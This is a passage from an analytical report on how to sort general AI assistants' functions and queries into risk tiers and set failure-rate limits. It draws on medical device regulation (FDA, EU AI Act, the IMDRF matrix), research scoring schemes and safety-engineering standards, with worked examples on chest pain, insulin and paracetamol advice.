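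Classification by domain lets a company look up its category in a public list before it builds anything. A company that sells software to rank job applicants knows that it is selling a high-risk system. This works less well when an employer pastes ten CVs into a general assistant and asks it to rank them, because the assistant does much the same job but nobody sold it for that purpose. The Act can treat the employer as the provider of a high-risk system. It provides no similar remedy when a private person asks the assistant about chest pain, because nobody would expect that person to take on a provider's duties.

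### Why intended use fits a chatbot badly

Device law and the AI Act both start from the maker's intended purpose. The maker of a general chatbot offers it for almost anything but usually disclaims the dangerous uses. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that general-purpose models carry statements telling people not to use them for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly uses them for health decisions. Classifying the assistant by its disclaimer would put it in the lowest tier, while classifying it by actual use would make it a medical device, a legal adviser and a homework tool at the same time. The FDA said in its 2024 briefing that it may struggle to classify a device by risk when the intended use is poorly defined.

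Narrowing a model's purpose is of limited help because the model keeps its general abilities. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that, in general models fine-tuned for a medical task, these abilities conflict with EU device law, which expects the provider to define, estimate, reduce and monitor the product's risks. For example, a hospital could buy a model to summarise discharge letters and find that staff can also ask it about drug doses.

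In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output* (*npj Digital Medicine*, March 2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether prompting can keep a model's output outside the US definition of a medical device. That definition excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions, partly on the condition that the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. The researchers wrote cases in which a clinician describes a patient, asks for advice, and asks again as the situation changes. They showed GPT-4 and Llama-3 either one or several examples of answers that FDA guidance would leave unregulated. Because the models' answers vary, they ran each combination of inputs five times and calculated the proportion of outputs that met the criteria for a device.

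Both models still gave device-like advice across a broad range of clinical settings, Weissman told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. They did so most often in emergencies. In a case of likely cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which Weissman considers reasonable for a bystander. But both also recommended giving oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which are tasks for a trained clinician.

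The result for emergencies partly reflects the rule itself. The guidance assumes that nobody can properly review advice in a time-critical emergency, so almost any useful answer would count as device-like. The two models are also old, and Rabanser and colleagues found that newer ones break rules less often. The study therefore can't show how often a current assistant would give device-like answers. It does show that a developer can't define a product's purpose just by instructing the model, and that someone has to check its output.

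Weissman suggests that regulators could look for better ways to confine a model to its approved use, or create a route for "generalised" decision support that isn't tied to a specific purpose. Weissman expects the general route to be easier, but doubts that anyone yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad scope. That route would in effect bring back a single tier for the whole product.

Some critics think existing law already covers more than developers admit. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the FDA should regulate ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, as a device because its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them to care. The agency's discussion paper gives little weight to labels. Hall Render reports that an answer can direct someone's actions without using words like "should" or "recommend", and that adding "talk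 to your doctor" may not change this. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises companies that have classified their tools as outside the FDA's authority to reconsider.

Hauglid and Mahler show the problems that can arise when one law relies on another's definition of purpose. Their example is a chatbot that acts as a virtual therapist, which could respond badly to signs of suicide risk or suggest alcohol for depression. It might still fall into the AI Act's minimal-risk class, because medical device law might not treat it as a device or might place it below the level that requires outside assessment. In either case, the AI Act's main safety requirements would not apply. They find a similar gap for software that writes up health records automatically, since it is uncertain whether such software is a medical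 device.

Their analysis predates the final Act, but the link they criticise survived, and the 2026 Omnibus restates it. If almost all medical software stays in Class IIa or above, as Solicitors Journal predicts, the gap will mainly affect chatbots whose makers claim no medical purpose, such as companions and wellness apps. The link may change, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify device law, would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws.

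### Functions as the unit for advance approval

The FDA already makes many decisions about software one function at a time. Its draft guidance on AI-enabled software defines a function as a distinct purpose of a product, which can be the whole intended use or part of it. The agency decides whether each function meets the definition of a device and, if so, whether to oversee it. A diabetes app might therefore contain a regulated insulin calculator and an unregulated food diary.

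To classify a general assistant by function, the developer would list its functions, with advice on minor rashes as one and advice on chest pain as another. The developer could assemble test questions for each, ask clinicians to write the marking scheme, and run a study with patients for functions in the top tier. A regulator could examine all of this before a function went live, but couldn't examine individual queries before users typed them.

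A function's definition needs to include its users, because the stakes depend on who relies on the answer. Chest pain advice for patients and chest pain advice for cardiologists should be separate entries, even if the assistant would give both groups the same answer.

At least one early conversational product has a function narrow enough to assess. Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to hold a conversation around a fixed protocol, under a clinician's supervision. The Congressional Research Service apparently did not count it as generative AI, but however it is classified, the FDA cleared it for a specific task and not as a model that can discuss anything.

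A sensible rule for dividing the list of functions would be to split a function whenever its parts differ clearly in stakes, and otherwise to leave it whole. If "health advice" is one function, good results on rashes can hide bad ones on heart attacks, as they did for Assistant B. But nobody can write enough tests to treat every symptom in every age group as a separate function. The FDA classifies about 1,700 device types, so a list of several hundred functions for an assistant doesn't seem absurd.

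Testing will miss a lot even when a function is narrow. Eglovitch quotes the FDA's concern that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing on a representative sample. Dividing a product into functions narrows the range for each one, but people can still describe chest pain in more ways than a developer can test. No list of functions will cover every use, either. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop held by the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, on how to tell medical from non-medical AI and what early signs might show that a product is expanding beyond its stated purpose. A developer could look for such signs by regularly sampling real conversations for uses missing from its list.

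### Conversations that drift

A list of functions works best when each exchange stays within one function, but real conversations often move between them. Someone might ask an assistant what long-acting insulin does, then what a normal morning blood sugar is. Then they mention their own reading and current dose, and ask whether two more units tonight would be about right. If the assistant replies "yes", it has given a dosing instruction. A reviewer who saw only the first two answers would classify the conversation as general education, but Innolitics reports that the FDA placed advice on adjusting this kind of insulin high on its risk grid.

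For this reason, according to Crowell & Moring, the FDA is looking at the risk of conversational devices over the course of realistic conversations. Hall Render says answers gradually become more directive as they become more specific, personal or focused on action. There may be no single message at which the conversation changes tier.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this to the older rules on decision support, which also depend on whether software directs someone's judgement and whether that person can check its reasoning. A regulator can answer both questions once for a conventional decision-support tool, because it gives the same kind of output each time, but for a chatbot the answers to these questions can change during a conversation.

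Developers can collect some evidence about conversations in advance by scripting typical ones, hiring actors to play patients, or replaying recorded exchanges. According to Innolitics, the tests the FDA proposes include one for drift out of scope over several turns and another for how quickly a system recognises an emergency as a case develops. The second matters for chest pain, because people often mention the worst symptom late. In such a test, a system could respond well to every message and still take six turns to say that the person needs an ambulance.

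Individual conversations are a poor unit to certify because there are far more possible conversations than functions, and no two are quite alike. It would work better to require developers to test each function in different kinds of conversation. Before approving advice on insulin doses, a regulator would want to see test conversations that start with a question about doses, some that reach the subject from general questions, and some in which the user tries to get a dose from an assistant that is supposed to refuse.

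A conversation can also end before the important fact comes up. If the person asks about the two extra units in a new chat, and the assistant has no memory of the old one, it won't have the earlier blood sugar reading.

### Can a single query have a tier?

Individual queries are hard to classify because a single message rarely contains enough information to judge its stakes. The reason to classify them anyway is that harm happens one answer at a time.

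People in different situations can type the same words, such as "How many paracetamol can I take in a day?" Most people who ask this have a headache, but one may have liver disease, another may have already taken a cold remedy that contains paracetamol, and another may be thinking about an overdose.

Averaging over these people doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one asker in 1,000 is in danger, and a bad answer would do that person 10,000 times as much harm as it would do anyone else. With ordinary harm set at 1, the average stakes are:

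0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ 11

About 91% of the expected harm comes from the one person in danger. A tier based on the average is too strict for the other 999 people and far too lax for that one. If the developer puts every painkiller question in the top tier to protect that person, the result is close to the single strict standard that tiers were supposed to replace.

A pharmacist who got the same question would ask who the medicine is for and what else that person is taking. An assistant can do that too, but then the unit to classify is the conversation rather than the query, because later messages determine the stakes of the first. Some people won't answer or won't tell the truth, and someone thinking about an overdose has a particular reason not to.

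Defenders of query-level tiers can reply that a query doesn't need evidence of its own. Developers and regulators can certify functions in advance, and software can assign each query to a function at run time. The paracetamol question would go to a function such as "advice on non-prescription medicines for the public". Developers would have tested that function for people with liver disease and people at risk of suicide, and it would be required to ask a follow-up question when the answer depends on something the user hasn't said. The message could stay ambiguous, because the function would have been designed and tested for the whole range of people who might send it.

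This reply seems to me to divide the labour correctly, but it moves the difficulty to matching queries with functions. A function's certificate doesn't protect users whose questions the software assigns to the wrong function. Some queries will also match no function on the list. If we copied the rule for new medical devices, these would go in the top tier, which is practical only if the list already covers most of the harmless things people ask.

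## Rating the stakes

Once a developer has a list of functions, someone has to assign each one to a tier. Regulators have worked on a version of this problem since at least 2014, when the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of device regulators, published a matrix for rating medical software.

### The IMDRF matrix

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) applies to software that has a medical purpose and isn't part of a hardware device. The rater first judges the patient's condition. The condition is critical if accurate or timely treatment is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. It is serious if treatment is important for avoiding unnecessary interventions or lasting harm but usually isn't urgent. It is non-serious if it progresses slowly and needs only minor treatment.

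The rater then judges what the software's output contributes to care. Output that treats or diagnoses leads to action immediately or soon. Output that drives care guides the next test or treatment, as in triage. Output that informs care doesn't prompt action in the near term. The two judgements give a category from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest). This category is separate from the US device class.

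| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that analyses brain scans to choose a treatment for acute stroke is in Category IV, because the patient may die and the right treatment depends on whether a clot or a bleed caused the stroke. An app that stores blood pressure readings for a doctor to review later is in Category I. Software offered for several conditions goes in the highest category that any of them would give. A general-purpose assistant would therefore have the rating of its most dangerous medical use even when answering a question about a rash, which is another reason to rate functions separately.

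Some of the IMDRF's own examples are surprising. It puts sound therapy for tinnitus (ringing in the ears) in Category III and an app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose in Category II, even though a mistake in the insulin dose could do far more damage. The sound therapy ranks higher because it treats the condition, whereas the insulin app only aids treatment.

The insulin rating may also conflict with another IMDRF rule. If lay people use software for a serious condition without specialist support, the rater should treat the condition as critical. That would move the insulin app to Category III, unless a clinician helps the patient use it.

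The matrix has no legal force in the United States and doesn't determine a device's class. The IMDRF describes it as a possible framework, not a regulatory classification, and FDA's web page *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, which reproduces the matrix, also calls it "possible". The FDA issued related IMDRF guidance on the clinical evaluation of such software in 2017 but withdrew it on January 7, 2026, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Manufacturers can still use the matrix to describe their products.

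A supplement, IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), lists more factors for a rater to consider, including who uses the software, where they use it, how late in the patient's care its output arrives, how autonomously it acts and whether anyone can follow its reasoning. It also covers indirect harm, such as a bias that makes decisions worse without directly injuring anyone. It doesn't assign scores to these factors, so two raters could weigh the same ones differently.

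### The FDA's two axes

The framework in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper rates the consequences of a wrong output instead of the patient's condition. One axis shows how severe the harm could be if someone relied on the output, from limited to severe. The other, the activity axis, shows how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring list its four positions:

| Position on the activity axis | What the function does | Example |
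|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives information without pointing to an action | A score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke |
| Informational, action-directing | Points the user towards a particular action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Action-taking, supervised | Acts while a health professional oversees it | Starting a set of clinical orders under a doctor's supervision |
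| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Acts without supervision | Prescribing antibiotics on its own |

Risk rises along both axes. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while advice about chest pain or a dose of basal (long-acting) insulin ranks high, even though the software only supplies information. Innolitics reports that, among functions that act autonomously, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. Those drugs could kill a patient whose stroke comes from a bleed.

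In these comparisons, the ratings differ mainly because of the consequences. Functions that differ on both axes are harder to compare. Software that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat has more control over the patient's care than an assistant that answers a question about chest pain, but the assistant's mistake could kill someone within the hour. To turn the grid into tiers, the FDA would have to decide how much extra autonomy is equivalent to a given increase in harm.

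It hasn't done so. The discussion paper also leaves open how the grid maps onto device Classes I to III, and Covington points out that it doesn't specify how much scrutiny to expect in each region. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them.

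*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As a function becomes more autonomous, people have fewer chances to stop a mistake, so harm becomes more likely. On this reading, the grid comes close to measuring stakes, although the chest pain case shows that autonomy is only a rough guide to how much people rely on an output.

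### From a rating to a demand for evidence

A rating matters only if it changes what the developer has to prove. The FDA's grid includes no numbers, but two proposals from researchers are more specific.

The first comes from CORE-MD, an EU-funded project on clinical evidence for high-risk devices. Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues (2025), in *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device software*, give a device one to three points on each of four scales:

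total score = condition + function + technical validation + clinical association

The scales for condition and function follow the IMDRF matrix, so a critical condition gets three points, as does software that treats or diagnoses. Technical validation gets one point if the developer tested the device on data from a broad range of outside settings, and three if all the test data came from the same setting as the training data. Clinical association gets one point if the output has a strong link to the patient's condition and people can easily oversee it, and three if the link is weak and oversight is impossible. The four scores add up to a total between 4 and 12.

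A device needs extensive clinical evaluation before approval if its condition and function scores add up to 5 or more, or if those two plus technical validation add up to 6 or more. A device that scores 12 would probably need a randomised trial. A device below the cut-offs could go on sale with less evidence, and its maker would collect more after release. In a consultation, 80% of clinical experts supported using a score of this kind.

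Rademakers and colleagues criticise earlier IMDRF guidance for conflating a device's function, the stage of the disease and the potential impact. But their first cut-off selects exactly the same devices as Categories III and IV of the matrix. It also keeps one of the matrix's odd results, because software that informs care in a life-threatening emergency gets the same 4 points as software that treats a trivial complaint.

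The main improvement is that poorly tested devices need more evidence. A device with 4 points for condition and function stays below the second cut-off only if it gets the best score for technical validation. Considering validation makes sense when deciding how much more evidence a developer needs, but it shouldn't affect the tier itself. Otherwise, a developer could move chest pain advice to a lower tier by testing it well, even though a wrong answer would be just as harmful.

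Rademakers and colleagues exclude large language models from their score, which has no official status. Their treatment of human oversight is still useful for chatbots. A device gets no credit for a manufacturer's plan to have a person check its output, because nobody knows how expert that person will be. It can get credit if checking is easy, for example when software outlines an organ on a scan and a clinician can see whether the outline is correct.

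The second proposal, MedJUDGE, is for language models that grade other models' output in healthcare. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) sorts these uses into three clinical tiers, each with its own list of requirements.

| Tier | Effect on patients | Example | Expert validation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (low) | No direct effect | Summarising research | Panel at one site | Fix the model version and log dates |
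| B (moderate) | Indirect, and a person must verify the output | Checking the quality of clinical notes | Specialists at several sites | Recalibrate every quarter |
| C (high) | Direct influence on care | Supporting triage | Several institutions, with replication | Continuous |

Other requirements become stricter in higher tiers. A developer can skip tests against hostile inputs in Tier A, but must test for prompt injection in Tier B and against a full set of attacks in Tier C. Three basic tests for bias apply in every tier, much as general controls apply to every medical device. Anyone who knows the tier can look up its requirements, which isn't yet possible with the FDA's grid.

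Nobody has tried the top tier in practice. Li and colleagues reviewed 49 studies, all involving low or moderate risk, and present their pass marks for the bias tests as starting points that still need calibration. The tiers would also need changes to work for a health assistant. Advice about a rash and advice about chest pain both directly influence what a patient does, so both would be in Tier C.

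MedJUDGE includes mandatory verification by a person in its definition of Tier B, whereas CORE-MD gives no credit for a promise of such verification. CORE-MD's position seems safer for a public assistant, because the only person available to check the answer is usually the one who asked.

### What a grid can miss

The IMDRF lists about 15 factors that can make medical software more or less dangerous, including how much users rely on it and whether they can detect its errors. It reduced them to two because a manufacturer's statement of intended use doesn't reveal the rest. Raters who know more about a function can consider more of these factors.

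Some mistakes are reversible. Someone who follows a bad diet plan can stop when they notice it isn't working, but someone who injects too much long-acting insulin can't take it back out. The IMDRF's definitions mention irreversible harm only when describing the patient's condition. Reversibility is better considered separately, because a developer can sometimes make a mistake reversible by changing the design.

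Time pressure makes it less likely that anyone will catch a mistake. A person with a mild rash can ask a pharmacist the next day, while a person with chest pain may have to decide within minutes.

A user's ability to spot an error also depends on their expertise and the type of output. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA is asking about functions used by generalists instead of specialists. The agency is also considering a higher rating for software that measures something or processes a signal. A doctor can question a recommendation that doesn't fit the patient's symptoms, but may have no independent way to check a number that software calculated from a blood sample.

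The FDA may account for this by rating the consequences of such functions as more severe. The overall rating would then probably be about right, but the reason for it would be less clear, because an error that nobody can see makes harm more likely without making it more severe. If raters record likelihood and severity separately, a developer can see whether to make mistakes easier to notice or less damaging.

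Sending too many people for urgent care can also do harm. Hall Render list unnecessary treatment, pressure on resources, anxiety and a gradual loss of trust. If raters count only missed emergencies, a developer can make an assistant look safe by having it send everyone with chest pain to hospital. Raters should therefore describe both missed emergencies and false alarms. For chest pain, false reassurance determines the tier because it can be fatal, but the tier's requirements should still limit false alarms.

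The rating of a single answer should leave out the number of users, because advice about a rash is equally dangerous to the person who receives it however many other people use the assistant. The number of users does affect the total harm, so a developer needs to track it alongside the tier.

### A procedure for two tiers

For a scheme with an upper and a lower tier, these considerations suggest the following procedure:

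1. Describe the function, who will use it and what will happen to its output.
2. Describe the worst wrong answers it could plausibly give, including both false reassurance and false alarm.
3. Judge how bad the result would be if someone acted on each answer, and whether they could undo it.
4. Judge how likely it is that someone would act before anyone noticed the mistake, given the function's autonomy, the time available and the user's expertise.
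5. Put the function in the upper tier if a mistake could cause death or lasting harm and nobody is likely to catch it in time. Otherwise, put it in the lower tier.
6. Write down the reasons and the expected number of uses.

If the raters know too little about a function, it starts in the upper tier, just as a new kind of medical device starts in Class III. The test in step 5 is crude, and a scheme with more tiers would need finer distinctions. But the test's two conditions help raters see what they disagree about.

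### Trying it outside medicine

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how long they have to appeal an eviction order, and it gives the deadline for a different court. The answer is just a number of days, so it would be at the bottom of the FDA's activity axis. But the tenant will probably plan around it, can't easily tell that it's wrong, and may lose their home if the court refuses a late appeal. Giving appeal deadlines therefore belongs in the upper tier. It resembles the measurement software that the FDA is considering rating more strictly, because in both cases a bare fact can be dangerous if the user can't check it.

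A question about whether a freelancer can deduct the cost of a desk is usually less serious. If the assistant is wrong, the freelancer may pay too much tax, or may owe the difference with interest and perhaps a penalty. They can often correct the return later, so the lower tier is reasonable for routine deductions. Wrong answers about undeclared income or foreign accounts can lead to much larger penalties, or even prosecution, so answering those questions should be a separate function in the upper tier.

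An agent that deletes files to free up disk space is at the top of the activity axis, but the harm depends on the computer it runs on. A user with a recent backup can restore a deleted file in a few minutes, while a company may never recover its customer records if the agent deletes the only copy. The developer can't know which situation applies when it releases the agent, so the function should start in the upper tier.

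The developer could then change the design to reduce the stakes. For example, the agent could move files to a recycling bin for 30 days, or check that a working backup exists before it deletes anything. Innolitics reports that the FDA's proposed tests for medical agents include checking whether the agents stop for human approval before irreversible actions. Stopping for approval also reduces the stakes, provided the person has enough time and information to make a real decision.

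The activity axis works for all three cases, even if it underrates the legal deadline. Severity is harder to apply outside medicine, because the medical definitions refer to death and disability. The designers of a general scheme would have to decide whether losing a home is as bad as a week in hospital, and how to compare either with losing a company's records. No formula will settle these comparisons, but raters could agree on a few reference cases in each field, such as a missed eviction deadline for law, and compare new functions with those.

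### Six questions and two raters

In this hypothetical example, a health assistant receives 1,000,000 questions a day, of which 10,000 (1%) belong in the upper tier and 990,000 in the lower one. Two careful raters, Ana and Ben, apply the procedure to the functions behind six of these questions.

| Question | Plausible harm from a wrong answer | Ana | Ben | Tier used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can I put on a poison ivy rash? | A few more days of itching | Lower | Lower | Lower |
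| My chest hurts. Should I go to the emergency department? | Death from an untreated heart attack | Upper | Upper | Upper |
| My blood sugar was high this morning. Should I take two more units of long-acting insulin tonight? | Dangerously low blood sugar overnight | Upper | Upper | Upper |
| Should I stop my blood thinner before I see the dentist? | A stroke | Lower | Upper | Upper |
| How many paracetamol can I take in a day? | Liver damage | Lower | Upper | Lower, with follow-up questions |
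| I've had a mild headache for three days. Could it be a brain tumour? | A delayed diagnosis, or an unnecessary scan | Lower | Upper | Lower |

They agree on the first three questions but disagree about the others for different reasons.

In the blood thinner case, Ana and Ben disagree about whether someone will catch the mistake. Ana expects the dentist to ask about medicines before starting treatment. Ben replies that the patient may stop taking the drug several days earlier, when nobody is checking. Ben's argument is stronger, because Ana credits the assistant with a check that its developer doesn't control.

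With paracetamol, Ana is thinking of someone with an ordinary headache, who can compare the answer with the limit printed on the packet. Ben is thinking of the few people for whom the usual limit is dangerous, and who may not feel ill until the damage has begun.

The lower tier is acceptable here only if the assistant asks the follow-up questions a pharmacist would ask and moves the conversation to the upper tier when a reply suggests danger. This rating is the least secure of the six because it depends on the user's replies.

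They disagree about which function the headache question belongs to. Ben points out that a headache can be a sign of bleeding in the brain, which needs immediate treatment. Ana would put sudden or severe headaches in a separate emergency function and rate this one as a mild, persistent symptom. Tumours are a rare cause of such headaches, and someone falsely reassured can still see a doctor if the pain continues. Ana also gives more weight to the needless scans people would have if the assistant treated every headache as an emergency. The lower tier is reasonable as long as the assistant reliably recognises the symptoms that belong in the emergency function.

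Disagreements like these can greatly change the size of the upper tier. If people ask about paracetamol doses 10,000 times a day and Ben's rating prevails, the upper tier doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 questions. The 1% figure therefore depends on the raters as well as on what people ask.

The lower tier also matters. If the assistant fails equally often in both tiers, it gives 99 wrong answers in the lower tier for every one in the upper tier. The lower tier then does more total harm unless the average upper-tier mistake is at least 99 times as harmful. That is easy to believe when comparing a rash with a heart attack, but less obvious when comparing a dangerous dose of paracetamol with a badly timed break from a blood thinner.

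## Setting a robustness figure for each tier

A developer who puts chest pain advice in the upper tier still needs to set a maximum failure rate for it. One way is to decide how much harm is tolerable in a year and calculate the failure rate that would keep harm within that limit.

### From tolerable harm to a failure rate

The number of serious harms (deaths or lasting injuries) to expect from a tier in a year is:

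serious harms = N × p × s

Here N is the number of queries a year, p is the failure rate and s is the chance that a failure causes serious harm. If H is the largest number of serious harms that a regulator or developer will tolerate in a year, the highest acceptable failure rate is:

p = H / (N × s)

The health assistant in the earlier example receives 10,000 upper-tier questions a day, or 3,650,000 a year. With H = 10 and s = 0.01:

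p = 10 / (3,650,000 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00027

So the assistant may fail on about one upper-tier question in 3,650. At that rate, it would give about 1,000 unacceptable answers a year, or nearly three a day, and about ten of them would lead to serious harm.

The developer can count N once the assistant is running, although the count will be too low if the software fails to recognise some upper-tier questions. Estimating s is much harder. Suppose that 10% of the people who get false reassurance about chest pain are in real danger, that half of those follow the advice, and that a fifth of those who follow it suffer serious harm. Then s is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01. But if each true value is double the guess, the true s is 0.08, eight times the estimate, so a tenfold error is quite possible.

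| True value of s | Tolerable failure rate | Serious harms a year if the assistant fails once in 3,650 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0027 (1 in 365) | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.00027 (1 in 3,650) | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.000027 (1 in 36,500) | 100 |

Underestimating s does far more damage than overestimating it. A developer who thinks these three values are equally likely should use their average, 0.037, which gives a limit of about 1 in 13,500. Uncertainty about s makes the requirement nearly four times as strict as the middle estimate would.

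H is a value judgement, and so is the choice of which injuries count as serious. The assistant also saves people by sending them to hospital in time, which is a good reason to offer it. But if a developer could use those rescues to justify a higher H, it would have little reason to fix avoidable failures.

Because the formula limits total harms per year, it lets products with fewer users fail more often per question. A small assistant with 100 upper-tier questions a day could fail on one in 37 and still cause only ten serious harms a year. Someone with chest pain would be unlikely to accept those odds just because few other people use the product. A scheme could therefore also limit the risk per question. In the main example, ten harms in 3,650,000 questions is about 2.7 per million. If the scheme enforced whichever limit was stricter, small products would have to meet this per-question limit,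 and very large ones would have to do better.

The same calculation works for the lower tier, which has 990,000 questions a day. If a failure there is a thousand times less likely to cause serious harm (s = 0.00001) and H is again 10, the tolerable failure rate is about 1 in 360. This is only ten times looser than the upper tier's limit because the lower tier has 99 times as many questions. The calculation also excludes minor harms, such as a few more days of itching, which may justify a stricter limit.

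### The rate depends on who is asking

A failure rate is an average over a particular mix of questions. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this mix the operational profile, a term from software engineering. They argue that ordinary benchmarks can't measure reliability when their questions differ from the ones users ask.

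For example, an assistant might fail on 1 in 10,000 chest pain questions with typical symptoms and 15 in 10,000 with unusual ones. If 10% of questions involve unusual symptoms, the overall failure rate is 0.00024, just inside the limit. If a clinic for older patients adopts the assistant and the share rises to 30%, the rate is 0.00052, nearly twice the limit, even though nobody has changed the software.

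The failures may also be concentrated in the cases where they do the most damage. The calculation for the upper tier allowed 1,000 failures a year with an average s of 0.01. If all of them involved heart attacks with unusual symptoms, and s for those was 0.2, they would cause 200 serious harms instead of ten. Assistant B had the same problem, and a single figure for the tier doesn't prevent it. Each function in the tier needs its own limit, and so do any groups of users or symptoms that the developer expects to be difficult.

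Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the standard definition of software reliability: the probability of running without failure for a set period in a set environment. By that definition, at one failure in 3,650 questions, the example assistant would have about a 6% chance of getting through a day without an upper-tier failure, assuming failures are independent. Their method similarly assumes that each task starts in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones, so it doesn't cover a conversation that drifts from general facts about insulin to a dose.

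### Numerical tiers in industry and aviation

Safety engineers have assigned numerical targets to tiers for decades. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that rarely has to act, such as a system that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high, each level sets a range for the average probability that the equipment fails when needed.

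| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

The upper-tier limit of 0.00027 is in the range for SIL 3, and a tenfold error in s moves it up or down a whole level. The comparison is loose, though, because these ranges are for equipment that has to act no more than once a year. A shutdown system that fails one time in 3,650 will probably never fail in the life of the plant, but the assistant gets that many questions by midday on most days. For equipment in frequent or constant use, IEC 61508 sets hourly limits, from 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures at SIL 1 down to 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4.

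In aviation, the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft determines how rare the failure must be and which design assurance level the software must meet.

| Design assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Typical limit per flight hour | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
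| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 |

The hourly limits apply to failures of the aircraft's systems, not to the software by itself. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets no failure rate. It lists objectives for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing code, and the list gets longer as the level rises. IEC 61508 also relies on development methods for software.

Both standards work this way because nobody can show such low rates by testing alone, as reliability researchers have pointed out since the early 1990s. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so even a thousand copies of a program running side by side would need more than a century to reach that total. The result would also hold only if the test conditions matched real use and nobody changed the program afterwards.

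The argument is weaker for a chatbot with a limit of 1 in 3,650, because a developer can put tens of thousands of questions to a model in a day, although clinicians take much longer to mark the answers. But the limit can quickly become too low to verify by testing. If s is really 0.1 and the assistant becomes ten times as popular, the limit falls to 1 in 365,000.

At that point, an aircraft manufacturer would rely on evidence about how it wrote the software. Its engineers can trace each part of the code to a written requirement, but no one can do that for the billions of numbers in a neural network. An AI developer would do better to reduce s, for example by having separate, simpler software show emergency advice whenever someone mentions chest pain. People would see the advice even when the model's answer was wrong.

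### When an assistant should decline to answer

A tier's failure rate covers thousands of questions, but the assistant has to decide whether to answer each one as it arrives. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes a scoring rule for this. A test gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1 stated in the test's instructions.

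If the model has a probability c of being right, its expected score from answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than declining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, and the terms in ct cancel to leave c > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | Better choice at 80% confidence |
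|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 | Decline |
| 0.99 | 99 | −19 | Decline |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.

By the same rule, if a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold should be k/(1 + k), so a wrong answer that is 999 times as bad requires 99.9% confidence. Kalai and colleagues say that ideal penalties might reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. With tiers, a developer could give a general-purpose model one threshold for questions about rashes and another for chest pain, without estimating the harm for each question.

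A confidence threshold and a failure rate are different requirements. If a model's confidence is accurate, a threshold of 0.99 guarantees only that at most 1% of its answers are wrong. To guarantee at most one failure in 3,650 with the threshold alone, it would have to be about 0.9997, with a penalty of 3,649 points. In practice a lower threshold might be enough, because the model's confidence in most of its answers would be well above the threshold.

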